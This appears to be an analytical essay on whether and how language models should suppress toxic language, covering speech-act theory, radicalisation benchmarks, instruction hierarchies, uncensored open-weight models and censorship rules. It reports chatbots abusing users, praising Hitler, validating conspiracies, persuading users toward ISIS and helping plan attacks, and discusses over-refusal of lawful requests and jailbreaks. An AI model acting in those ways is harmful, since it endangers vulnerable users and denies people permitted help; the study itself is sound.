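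The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that the harm is to the public environment. In a decent society, members of minorities can go about their day assured that others accept them as equals, and Waldron calls this assurance a matter of dignity. Posters reading "Muslims Out!" erode it bit by bit, like a "slow-acting poison". On this account, Grok's posts on X affected the public environment because everyone could see them, while the same words read by one person in a private conversation would barely affect it.

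*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model's outputs as speech acts. Stereotyping or demeaning a group is an illocutionary act, and the harm is its perlocutionary effect. This classification is useful because it separates what a system does from what happens to people afterwards, a distinction the word "harm" often blurs. These acts don't require swear words. For example, "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" demeans a group, while "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" erases one.

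Corvi and colleagues also hold that such an output entrenches a social hierarchy at the moment the system generates it. That claim is hard to accept as it stands, because a slur that an output filter deletes before anyone sees it doesn't plausibly entrench anything. Researchers could instead look for the further effects of such outputs on people's beliefs and feelings.

#### The missing attitude

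The main objection to this is that a program has no attitude to express. P. F. Strawson observed in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that if someone treads on your hand, the pain may be the same whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but only the contempt gives you good reason for resentment. Some accounts of slurs also depend on the speaker's attitude. In *Expressivism and the Offensiveness of Slurs*, Jeshion (2013) argues that a slur expresses contempt for its target. If a language model feels no contempt, its slurs may be unpleasant to hear without being insults from anyone.

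One reply is that the language fixes a word's meaning, whoever produces it. Hom (2008), in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets*, argues that the derogatory content of a slur comes from racist institutions and practices, independently of what the speaker feels. A child who repeats a slur without understanding it still says something derogatory about a group. Jeshion's account can allow much the same, since it holds that slurs express contempt by convention. This reply is convincing for slurs but less so for ordinary insults. No convention makes the line about the dial-up modem affectionate or cruel, and when nobody is speaking, no relationship between speaker and listener can settle which it is.

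Another reply is that the outputs do have a speaker. Nickel argued in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Green and Michel argued in 2022 that language programs perform "proxy speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them". On this view, a company speaks through its chatbot roughly as it does through a press officer.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts this for simple transactions but denies that it works for conversation in general. If a voice assistant orders socks when you asked for chocolate, the retailer owes you a remedy. But an assistant that is still learning your habits might promise to heat the oven at six and then fail to do it. The manufacturer made no such promise and could not have predicted the failure, and the program seems unable to owe anyone anything. This creates a responsibility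 gap, where we look for someone to hold responsible and find no suitable candidate. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to such programs or admit that their output is not really speech, and prefers the first option.

The responsibility gap looks much smaller for abuse than for broken promises, and Löhr more or less concedes this. The paper says that a company will take responsibility if its chatbot makes racist or sexist remarks, cites Tay as an example, and treats racist output as a sign of a defective product. The Grok case fits this too. xAI didn't mean for Grok to praise Hitler, but it controlled the instructions, could have tested the change first, and apologised. The gap is wider if a companion chatbot has adapted to one user over many months, or if a stranger has retrained an open-weight model and put it online. In the second case someone is responsible,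 but not the original developer.

The argument from harm doesn't depend on anyone being at fault. A loose roof tile hurts the person it falls on even if no builder was negligent, and the owner still has a good reason to fix the roof. However, the philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. Under that definition, something must make the setback wrongful, and an operator's carelessness could do so. Carelessness would not make the output an expression of contempt, but it would give the target a legitimate complaint.

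The third premise is therefore true if it is about actual intentions and distress, but less secure if it is about what readers believe. Abuse hurts partly because people think someone means it, so a user who knows that a chatbot has malfunctioned may be hurt less, though the ball-tossing study suggests that the difference can be small. This doesn't help readers who don't know that a bot wrote the abuse. Kilcher's bot, for example, posted on 4chan among people and without a label, so its readers had every reason to react as they would to a person.

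### Harm from polite text

Suppressing toxic language reduces harm only to the extent that the text it removes is harmful. Some text flagged as toxic, such as the sentences about beer and salmon, is harmless, and removing it helps nobody. The more serious problem is harmful text that no test for rudeness would flag.

The Christchurch Call Foundation has built a benchmark, Elevate, that tests 11 chatbots for one such danger. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, and streamed the attack on Facebook. In a November interview, *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, the foundation's Mackenzie Rice told Jankowicz (2026) that the test was needed because most earlier work had looked at practical help for attackers, such as planning and propaganda. Her team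 wanted to know how chatbots affect someone whose motive for violence is still forming.

The benchmark has two kinds of conversation. In some, a simulated user seeks information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or give only a partial answer. In others, the user brings a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it worse. According to Windeler and Rice in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, the team based the users' messages on open-source intelligence and had them checked by a panel that included practitioners who work with people leaving violent extremism. Judges then assess the whole conversation against a rubric. The most basic requirement is that the chatbot must not push the user towards more extreme views, for example by endorsing or introducing an extremist idea.

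A chatbot fails a conversation if a majority of the judges fail it. Jankowicz asked about people who are only venting, and Rice acknowledged that both the experts and the judges had disagreed about where harm begins. A pass or fail on Elevate is therefore a majority opinion about risk, much as a toxicity label is a majority opinion about rudeness. The two can differ, because a chatbot could be kind to the user in every sentence and still fail for warmly agreeing that the user's enemies deserve what is coming.

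In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) measured a similar risk for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. They sent 10 chatbots prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and coded about 1,800 responses. Gab.ai's Arya gave 162 high-risk responses out of 180. Among mainstream systems, about 1 in 30 responses were high-risk, and more than half actively challenged or redirected the user. High-risk responses more often reinforced a harmful narrative than directly incited violence, and the most common problem was validating conspiracy theories.

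These responses are hard for a toxicity filter to catch because of their tone. Dukić and colleagues found that mainstream companion chatbots were riskier than general-purpose ones because they were more likely to offer uncritical or emotional validation. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes some of the exchanges. After ten turns with a user who blamed feminism for harming men, the companion Nomi wrote, "I will no longer defend feminism." Arya told a user afraid of migrants, "Arm your household now." Neither sentence contains an insult, and the second could be harmless in another context.

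The average risk score of the mainstream systems also rose over a conversation, from 1.6 at the start to 2.1 at the end on a five-point scale. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) similarly found that concerning behaviour accumulated over conversations with simulated users who had mental health problems, more steeply when the user had mania or psychosis than when the user had depression. Some conversations hardly escalated, and others deteriorated early and then recovered. A classifier that scores one reply at a time would miss most of this, since each reply may be only slightly worse than the last.

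Models can also argue politely for terrible things when asked. In tests for *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used "empathic and coercive arguments" when asked to persuade a user to join ISIS. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on newer models in February 2026 for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models now almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Developers can evidently train this behaviour away, but they have to target the content, because the language is already polite.

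These tests used simulated users or researchers' prompts, so they measured what chatbots wrote, not whether anyone's beliefs changed or how much violence resulted. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes radicalisation by chatbot as possible but "exceedingly rare". Real attacks have involved chatbots in other ways. Windeler and Rice mention the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, where the attacker allegedly used ChatGPT for planning and OpenAI did not alert the local police, although its safety team had recommended it. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that in a test published in March 2026 by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, 8 of 10 popular chatbots helped users posing as teenagers to plan violent attacks. A chatbot can give such help politely, but the same test also found that Character.AI encouraged violence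 seven times without prompting, which is closer to toxic language.

The fourth premise is only partly true. Suppressing toxic language can reduce the harm caused by abusive wording, such as the Michigan student's fright. It does little about flattery, conspiracy theories or attack plans, and it may leave a model's covert prejudice intact. A developer who reports a toxicity rate near zero has shown that the model is polite, but needs a different test to show whether it is safe for someone with a grievance.

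### How the argument applies to the five cases

The argument is strongest for the tutor. The pupil did not ask for abuse, reads it directly, and is at an age when the bullying research is most worrying. The program has some borrowed authority, and there is an obvious operator to hold responsible. Removing the insult would remove nearly all of the harm without making the lesson worse. The Gemini incident was a real case much like this, though the student was an adult.

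When a harasser uses a model to write abuse, the harasser supplies the intention. The target receives a human attack that a machine helped to write, so the research on human abuse applies almost directly. How much suppression helps is less clear. Anyone can write one cruel message without a model, so refusing to write it may protect the target very little. Refusing to write 500 different messages, or a detailed rape fantasy like those Grok posted in 2025, probably protects the target more, since few harassers would spend hours writing them.

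When a man asks a model to roast him, the abuse usually doesn't harm him, because he is both the reader and the target, he consented to it, and he wants to laugh. He could misjudge his own reaction, or keep asking for abuse because he is depressed. Those risks are reasons to pay attention to how he responds, and a good model might notice the problem. If a toxicity classifier scores ordinary roast jokes at 0.9, it has correctly detected rude language, even though the jokes do no damage.

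The moderator reads slurs to recognise them, and a list of examples doesn't address or rank anyone. The desensitisation studies suggest that a person who reads hateful text all day may come to find it less shocking, but the job carries that risk even if a model refuses to supply examples. Refusal could even increase the total harm if it leaves the moderator unable to spot a new slur that people are already using against someone.

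The novelist is the hardest case. A slur spoken by a character keeps its conventional meaning, and a reader from the group it targets may find the page painful. But the author isn't ranking that group as inferior by writing the line, just as an actor who plays a judge isn't sentencing anyone. Still, a novel can portray bigotry to expose it or to make it attractive, and the second kind could influence readers as propaganda does. A request to a model for three lines of dialogue doesn't show which kind of novel they will appear in, and the more dangerous kind might well contain fewer slurs.

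## The user's claim to decide

In four of the five test cases, somebody asked for the toxic text. A developer who refuses such a request overrides a person who may know much better why the text is wanted. The argument that the user should decide has three premises:

1. An adult may read and write offensive text in private, as long as it harms nobody else.
2. A language model is a tool for reading and writing.
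3. A tool should do what its owner asks.

If all three are true, a model should write toxic text whenever an adult owner wants it for private use.

In *Uncensored Models* (2023), Eric Hartford, who publishes models without built-in refusals, argues that an AI running on its owner's computer should do what the owner wants. "My toaster toasts when I want," Hartford writes. Open models of the time had learned their refusals from ChatGPT's answers, which Hartford thought reflected American popular culture and progressive politics. Hartford wants Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other group to have a model of their own. The essay also argues that novelists need characters who do evil things, as in *Game of Thrones*, and that many models refused to help write them. Finally, Hartford argues that people can add the restrictions they prefer only to a model that doesn't already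 have somebody else's, which the essay calls composability.

The cultural argument is right that one standard won't suit everyone. The Decoder reports that Joanne Jang of OpenAI has said much the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that even for one person, good conversation means different things in science, democratic debate and creative work. But the cultural argument alone gives no reason to deny a hate group its own model. The point about composability is weaker because a civil model with adjustable settings also gives people a choice, so the point applies only to restrictions that users can't lift.

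### What an adult may do in private

The claim about private reading and writing goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Under Mill's harm principle, society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and his "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." If a man spends his evenings reading vicious jokes, his neighbours may argue with him or avoid him, but they may not take the jokes away just because the jokes disgust them.

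Mill excluded children from the principle, and he thought words could lose their protection when the setting made them dangerous. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

Private reading can affect other people indirectly, by making the reader more prejudiced, as the Polish experiment described earlier suggests. Mill accepted that private habits have such effects, but thought society should usually tolerate them for the sake of freedom. That seems right here, because the experiment was small and the same argument would also apply to old newspapers and many novels.

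However, the freedom to write something doesn't include a right to help with writing it. An adult should be free to compose a cruel limerick, but a ghostwriter who declines to write it hasn't censored anyone. The argument therefore depends on whether a language model is more like a pencil or a ghostwriter.

### Pencil or ghostwriter

Users differ in how much of the toxic language they supply themselves. Someone who asks for a translation of an abusive letter supplies all of it, while someone who asks for 500 new insults leaves the model to invent nearly all of it.

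OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". Under the spec, the model should translate, summarise, classify or correct text that a user supplies, even if it would have to refuse to write such text from scratch. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the content, so reworking it adds little risk. A woman who receives a threat in a language she can't read should therefore be able to get it translated.

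Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for altering open-weight models, also regards AI models as tools. He compares them to search engines in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report from May 2026. But the report also quotes Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, who describes altered models cheerfully encouraging people who talk about building a bomb. A pencil can't encourage anyone, and a search engine can only find encouragement that someone else has written.

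Owners don't have unlimited control even over ordinary tools. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford published a critique and a reply, both written by OpenAI's GPT-4. According to the critique, AI can affect a whole society, unlike a toaster. The reply compares AI to driving, where the law punishes bad drivers instead of banning everyone from the road. This comparison supports the critics at least as much, because governments also license drivers and require every car to have brakes. But how far society should limit a tool depends on how it can affect other people, and a limerick that stays on its author's laptop can do them very little harm.

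The argument from ownership is therefore strongest for an adult running an open-weight model at home. Most people instead send requests to a model that a company owns and runs on its own computers. Hartford largely concedes the point, calling it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist controversial and dangerous questions.

### Whether a company may decline

A company can also argue that its chatbot's answers are the company's own speech, because it chose the training data, shaped the model's manner and put its name on the product. xAI apologised for what Grok wrote, whereas nobody thinks Microsoft is speaking when a customer types an insult into Word.

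American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that stage of the case. These disputes are about what the law may impose on a company, and a company doesn't need to win them to turn down a customer's request.

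A company that treats its chatbot's output as its own speech when it refuses a novelist's request should also treat the output as its own speech when the chatbot abuses a student. If it disowns the abuse because the model is only a tool, it has a weaker case for refusing on grounds of conscience. It can still refuse in order to protect third parties or its own reputation, and OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the aims of its rules.

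Mill would have allowed a company to decline a user's request, since he thought people were free to avoid those they disapproved of. He also feared that social pressure could be as oppressive as law. Weidmann has a similar worry about AI, telling NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. It is an inconvenience to a novelist if one company's model won't write bigoted dialogue, but if every good model has the same restriction, it starts to affect which books people write.

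OpenAI's own reasoning supports the user's claim. In its October 2025 Model Spec, the company predicts that AI will become something like basic internet infrastructure, and gives this as a reason to keep unchangeable rules to a minimum. People would object if a telephone company cut off their calls for swearing. As a model comes to resemble a utility, the company needs better reasons to refuse lawful private requests.

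### Where the user's claim holds

The claim is strongest for the man who wants to be roasted, because he requests the insults, reads them and is their target. Hartford's essay describes a similar case, in which Hartford asked ChatGPT for the worst and most obscene insults possible and it refused. Under OpenAI's later rules, the model should supply the insults, though perhaps not the X-rated parts. Mill's principle is about force, so it doesn't rule out checking on a man who seems depressed.

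The novelist's claim is nearly as strong while the book is a draft. Publishing it can hurt other people, but that is a separate, public decision, and readers can criticise the author for it. A word processor doesn't screen the manuscript in advance, and three lines of dialogue seem too little reason for a model to treat the book as harmful. The novelist can also argue, regardless of who owns the system, that a writing assistant that can't write villains is a poor one.

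A moderator hardly needs to appeal to autonomy, because the work protects other people. OpenAI's rule on text supplied by the user covers a moderator who pastes in messages to classify. A moderator who asks for new examples of slurs has to rely instead on the exception for critical, analytical and educational contexts.

The argument doesn't cover the harasser, whose text is neither private nor harmless. Hartford is right that users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are with a knife, but others can be responsible too. A shopkeeper shares the blame if he sells a knife to a customer who has just said he plans to stab someone. OpenAI applies a similar principle to illegal acts. The model should normally assume good intentions, but once a user reveals an illicit purpose, it should refuse even help it would otherwise have given.

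Angry drafts are a harder case than harassment because people often write things they never send. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the version OpenAI published in October 2026 says the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but shouldn't treat its own prediction of that regret as the user's decision. This approach is sensible for a furious message to a landlord, but not for the tenth message to a former partner who has asked for no contact.

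No part of the argument applies to the tutor, because the pupil is a child, the school or its supplier controls the program, and nobody asked for an insult. A tool that abuses its user unprompted isn't obeying its owner. Respect for the user's choice is therefore a reason to suppress unsolicited toxicity, and people who want models to obey users should want them to be civil by default.

### Defaults that users can change

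Companies have responded to these differences with adjustable settings, so that the model is civil unless someone with enough authority asks for something else. OpenAI ranks instructions in five levels. Root rules are at the top and are fixed. Below them come system rules, which only OpenAI can change, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines are at the bottom, and even hints in the context can override them. When two instructions conflict, the model follows the one from the higher level, or the later one if they are at the same level.

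Suppose a tutoring company forbids swearing and a pupil asks for a story told by a foul-mouthed pirate. The model should write the story without swearing, because the company outranks the pupil. On a service with no such rule, asking for a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing.

The rules in the October 2025 version can be arranged by who is able to change them.

| Kind of text | OpenAI's starting rule | Who can change it |
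|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Avoid it | The user, even by implication |
| Abuse of an individual | No gratuitous abuse | The user or developer, by explicit instruction |
| Erotica and extreme gore | Only in suitable contexts, such as science, history, news or art | OpenAI |
| Hateful content about protected groups | None, except depictions in critical, analytical or educational contexts | Nobody |

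Read literally, the rules permit a novelist's gory murder scene more clearly than the murderer's racist remark, because only the rule on gore mentions art. But the scene may need the remark to be believable. When OpenAI announced an earlier version of the rules in February 2025, it promised freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions". An explicit exception for fiction would fit that promise better.

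OpenAI also limits personalisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, where customisation may change guidelines but not the rules above them. On a plain reading, a sarcastic personality setting could make the model swear more, but abuse would still require an explicit request. This protection is useful because someone who picked "sarcastic" from a menu months ago may not have agreed to being called worthless.

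The current version of the Model Spec appeared on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how it was reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz compared it with the previous version and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules, and context can still override guidelines.

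Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. It trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of principles, as *SpecEval* (2025) describes. Mowshowitz contrasts that document's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback unless the business running the service has restricted this, and Claude is meant to ignore a business's instructions to demean users in ways they wouldn't want. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy prohibits erotic chats.

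The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI is stricter on paper. It bars users from generating content that facilitates hate speech, harassment or "the insulting of others", though Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. A roast the user requested would need either such an exception or a generous reading of "others".

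A model's behaviour can differ from what its company's published rules intend. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it. A novelist may therefore meet a refusal that no rule requires, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

### Age checks and the shelved adult mode

Settings for adults work only if a service can tell who is an adult. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has tighter limits on violence, self-harm and explicit sexual or graphic content. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls the launch an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. That doesn't follow for text that adults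 want and children shouldn't have, because withholding it from children, like setting an age limit on a film, doesn't imply that it harms adults. Elgan's argument is stronger for harms that no user would choose, since adults would benefit from those protections too.

*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teen version, the promised guardrails did not work as described.

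Age estimation makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of a service's 1,000 users are minors. If the system correctly identifies 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, 10 minors get the adult version and 45 adults get the teen version. A third of the 135 people under teen restrictions are then adults. They can usually fix this only by giving the company a document or a photograph, which is a lot to ask of someone who only wants some crude humor.

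OpenAI's plan for an adult mode that allowed erotica shows how uncertain such settings can be. Any adults-only setting for abusive language would need the same age checks. After OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and developers asked for what the company called a "grown-up mode". In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would get erotica, and wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world".

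In March 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shelved ChatGPT's erotic mode indefinitely after two delays. According to TechSpot, OpenAI confirmed the hold and said it was refocusing on other products. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date.

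It is reasonable to want evidence about emotional attachment, and Mill's principle doesn't oblige a company to sell erotica. But the episode shows how little control users have over a hosted service. Altman had publicly accepted the argument from autonomy, yet the feature still depended on what staff, advisers and investors would tolerate. Users can sometimes go elsewhere. TechSpot describes Grok, for example, as having a "Spicy" mode and looser guardrails.

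### Whether open-weight models make suppression pointless

Some critics think suppressing toxic language is futile because anyone can get a model that never refuses. NPR reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 open-weight models altered to remove their refusals, compared with about 600 in 2024. These models run on their users' own computers, so the original developers can't monitor what people do with them. NPR also cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

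Howard (2023) makes a more general version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard argues that a language model is a general-purpose device, and that nobody can build one that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can build a computer that can't send a blackmail threat. Howard concludes that trying to control AI models is pointless, and that the law should instead hold people responsible for how they use them. But Howard was arguing against a proposal to license the development of powerful models, and a company that makes its own chatbot civil doesn't stop anyone from developing another.

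The usual reply is that most people use what they are given. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019) and found that people were considerably more likely to end up with an option when it was the default. The size of the effect varied a lot, and the studies weren't about chatbots. The number of altered models on Hugging Face doesn't show how many people use them, so it doesn't settle the question either.

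The reply succeeds for unsolicited toxicity even without those studies. The pupil isn't looking for a crueller tutor, so the 6,000 unrestricted models elsewhere don't affect whether this model should insult him.

The objection that refusals are futile is partly right when the user is a harasser. Suppose a chatbot refuses 100 people who each want abuse to send to someone, and 60 of them get it from another model or write it themselves. The refusals still spare 40 targets. But the 60 who persist are probably the most determined, and may well include the most dangerous, so the refusals could prevent much less than 40% of the harm.

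The futility objection also weakens the complaint about censorship, because a critic can't consistently claim both that refusals stop nobody and that they silence writers. If an unrestricted model is easy to get, a refusal from ChatGPT delays the novelist only a little. If it is hard to get, the refusal hinders the novelist more but also stops more harassers.

In one respect, refusals can hurt novelists more than harassers. A novelist who has to switch to a weaker model to write a bigoted character may get worse dialogue. The same switch may barely slow down a harasser who needs only one sentence, because a cruel message doesn't have to be well written to hurt.

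## Who may draw the line for everyone

A rule can be good even when the people who impose it have no right to do so. Nearly everyone would agree that a tutoring program shouldn't call a pupil stupid, but that doesn't entitle a few companies or governments to decide what counts as toxic for hundreds of millions of people who never chose them. Definitions can also differ a lot. A crude insult to a president and his government is toxic under Perspective's definition but isn't hate speech under the United Nations' definition. A Turkish court restricted some of Grok's posts for insulting the country's president.

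### One method, any definition

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to prevent harmful output are dual-use, meaning they can serve good or bad purposes. They write about alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, which includes suppressing toxic language. The paper won an award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference (LMU Munich, *ICML 2026*, 2026).

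The argument rests on how easily someone can retarget the methods. A training-data filter learns from raters' labels. If someone changes the label from "toxic" to "critical of the government" and hires different raters, the rest of the program can stay the same. Post-training relies on raters' preferences or a written list of principles, so picking loyal raters or editing the list changes the model's political slant without any new technique. Ball and Hackemann conclude that whoever defines the unwanted text determines whether the system protects people or oppresses them, and that every improvement in the methods also improves a censor's tools.

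They call control misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge it. A model that refuses to discuss a massacre clearly meets the first test. The second is harder to apply. A company that keeps its chatbot polite to please advertisers is serving its own interests, but most of its users may like the result.

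In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel define censorship as any intentional suppression of content by a state or corporation. That definition covers all alignment, and also an email provider's spam filter. They accept that censorship isn't always objectionable, so calling a rule against slurs censorship doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Their point about incentives is more useful. American law usually protects a social network from liability for what its users post, but it may not protect a company whose own model writes the text, so the company has a reason to suppress too much. They also report that before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about how to vote, even though such questions aren't toxic.

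Ball and Hackemann compare three stages at which someone could exert this kind of control. They use the term "inference-time control" for measures that work while the model is running, such as guardrails and the system prompt (instructions that the company places before the user's message).

| | Training-data filtering | Post-training | Inference-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining pipeline | The model's parameters | The running service |
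| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of making changes | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, but the reasons for them are clear. A model can't reproduce information that was missing from its pretraining data unless someone supplies it later, in post-training or in a prompt. Post-training changes the parameters, but further training or a cleverly worded prompt can undo much of its effect. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but doing so doesn't remove any information from the model.

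Removing text from the training data is the deepest kind of control and the hardest for users to notice. If a guardrail blocks the novelist's request, the novelist sees a refusal, and the company can lift the restriction. If the developer has removed every passage containing a certain slur, nobody sees a refusal, and no setting can restore what the model didn't learn. A developer therefore needs little authority to set a default that users can change, but a great deal to make a deletion that binds everyone.

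Most of Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes from China. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese companies remove politically "problematic" information from their training data and build lists of forbidden keywords. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half on political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

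Private owners can exert this control too, and it can produce toxic language as well as suppress it. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, and its tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to its system prompt. A new instruction to be more "politically incorrect" contributed to Grok's praise of Hitler.

Developers may also spread a government's censorship without intending to. Some Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has heavily influenced the training text available in that language.

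There is convincing evidence that governments and owners use these methods for political ends, but weaker evidence that research into toxic language helps them do so. China was censoring websites by keyword long before chatbots existed, and writing a system prompt takes almost no research. A government can also ban a foreign model, an objection that Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. But better classifiers probably do help censors, because a precise classifier can remove criticism of a leader and very little else, while a crude keyword filter blocks so many harmless sentences that people notice.

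Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. They mention suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots, the help that unprotected models could give to criminals, and the greater dangers of systems that act on their own. They ask researchers to think seriously about deliberate misuse and publish their conclusions.

A bad use doesn't discredit a general-purpose method. The same kind of lock can secure a medicine cabinet or a prison cell. Someone who opposes toxicity research because censors can use it has to show that the research helps censors more than it helps the people it protects, and the Chinese cases don't show that.

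Ball and Hackemann also discuss the view that suppression should remain imperfect. On this view, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's restrictions) are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the private networks people use to get past a national firewall. Leaving suppression imperfect is fairly practical for toxic language, because preventing unsolicited abuse seldom requires any defence against jailbreaks. The pupil, for example, isn't trying to trick the tutor into insulting him. Public bots like Tay are an exception, since a few users' tricks expose everyone else to the results. Defences against the model's own user matter mainly for solicited abuse, such as the harasser's, and they are also the defences a censor would most want.

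### What governments require

China has the most detailed rules on toxic text. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on November 1, 2025. Before a company collects data from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it must check the data again against the same limit, then filter what it has kept. In a manual review of at least 4,000 items, at least 96% must be acceptable.

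The 5% limit determines which sources a company may use, and the later filtering removes individual texts from those sources. Suppose two forums have 10,000 pages each. The first has 600 bad pages, or 6%, so the company can't use any of the forum, including its 9,400 harmless pages. The second has 400 bad pages, or 4%, so the company may use it but should filter those pages out.

"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of risk. Some overlap with toxic language, such as ethnic hatred, defamation, and discrimination by belief, gender, age or health. Others include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. The document therefore applies the same threshold to racist abuse and political dissent, which illustrates Ball and Hackemann's argument.

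The standard also sets requirements for refusals. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, covering the 17 political and discriminatory risks, and at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health. Assessors draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first set and, to limit over-refusal, at most 5% of those drawn from the second.

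These minimums are far below the 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that Ball and Hackemann report, so regulators may ask for more in practice than the standard requires. A standard of this type is formally a recommendation, but it supports the process for registering public chatbots with the authorities. Under its 2024 predecessor, ETO's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, companies had to submit a safety assessment when they filed. The Georgetown University centre that translated the new standard questions how enforceable its stricter parts are, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

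American federal rules take nearly the opposite approach. President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Their developers may not intentionally build in ideological judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma. It also criticizes a model's politeness, citing its assertion that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

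The order does not require a model to produce slurs, but it leaves unclear whether a company's rule against demeaning transgender people counts as civility or as ideology. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, which favours open rules over secret ones. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies ask which outputs a company's safety filters restrict. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

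The contract terms have changed several times. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, drafted a clause requiring contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their models followed the order's principles. The June draft removed the reference to commercial efforts, so contractors would have to ensure compliance (Jenner & Block, *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

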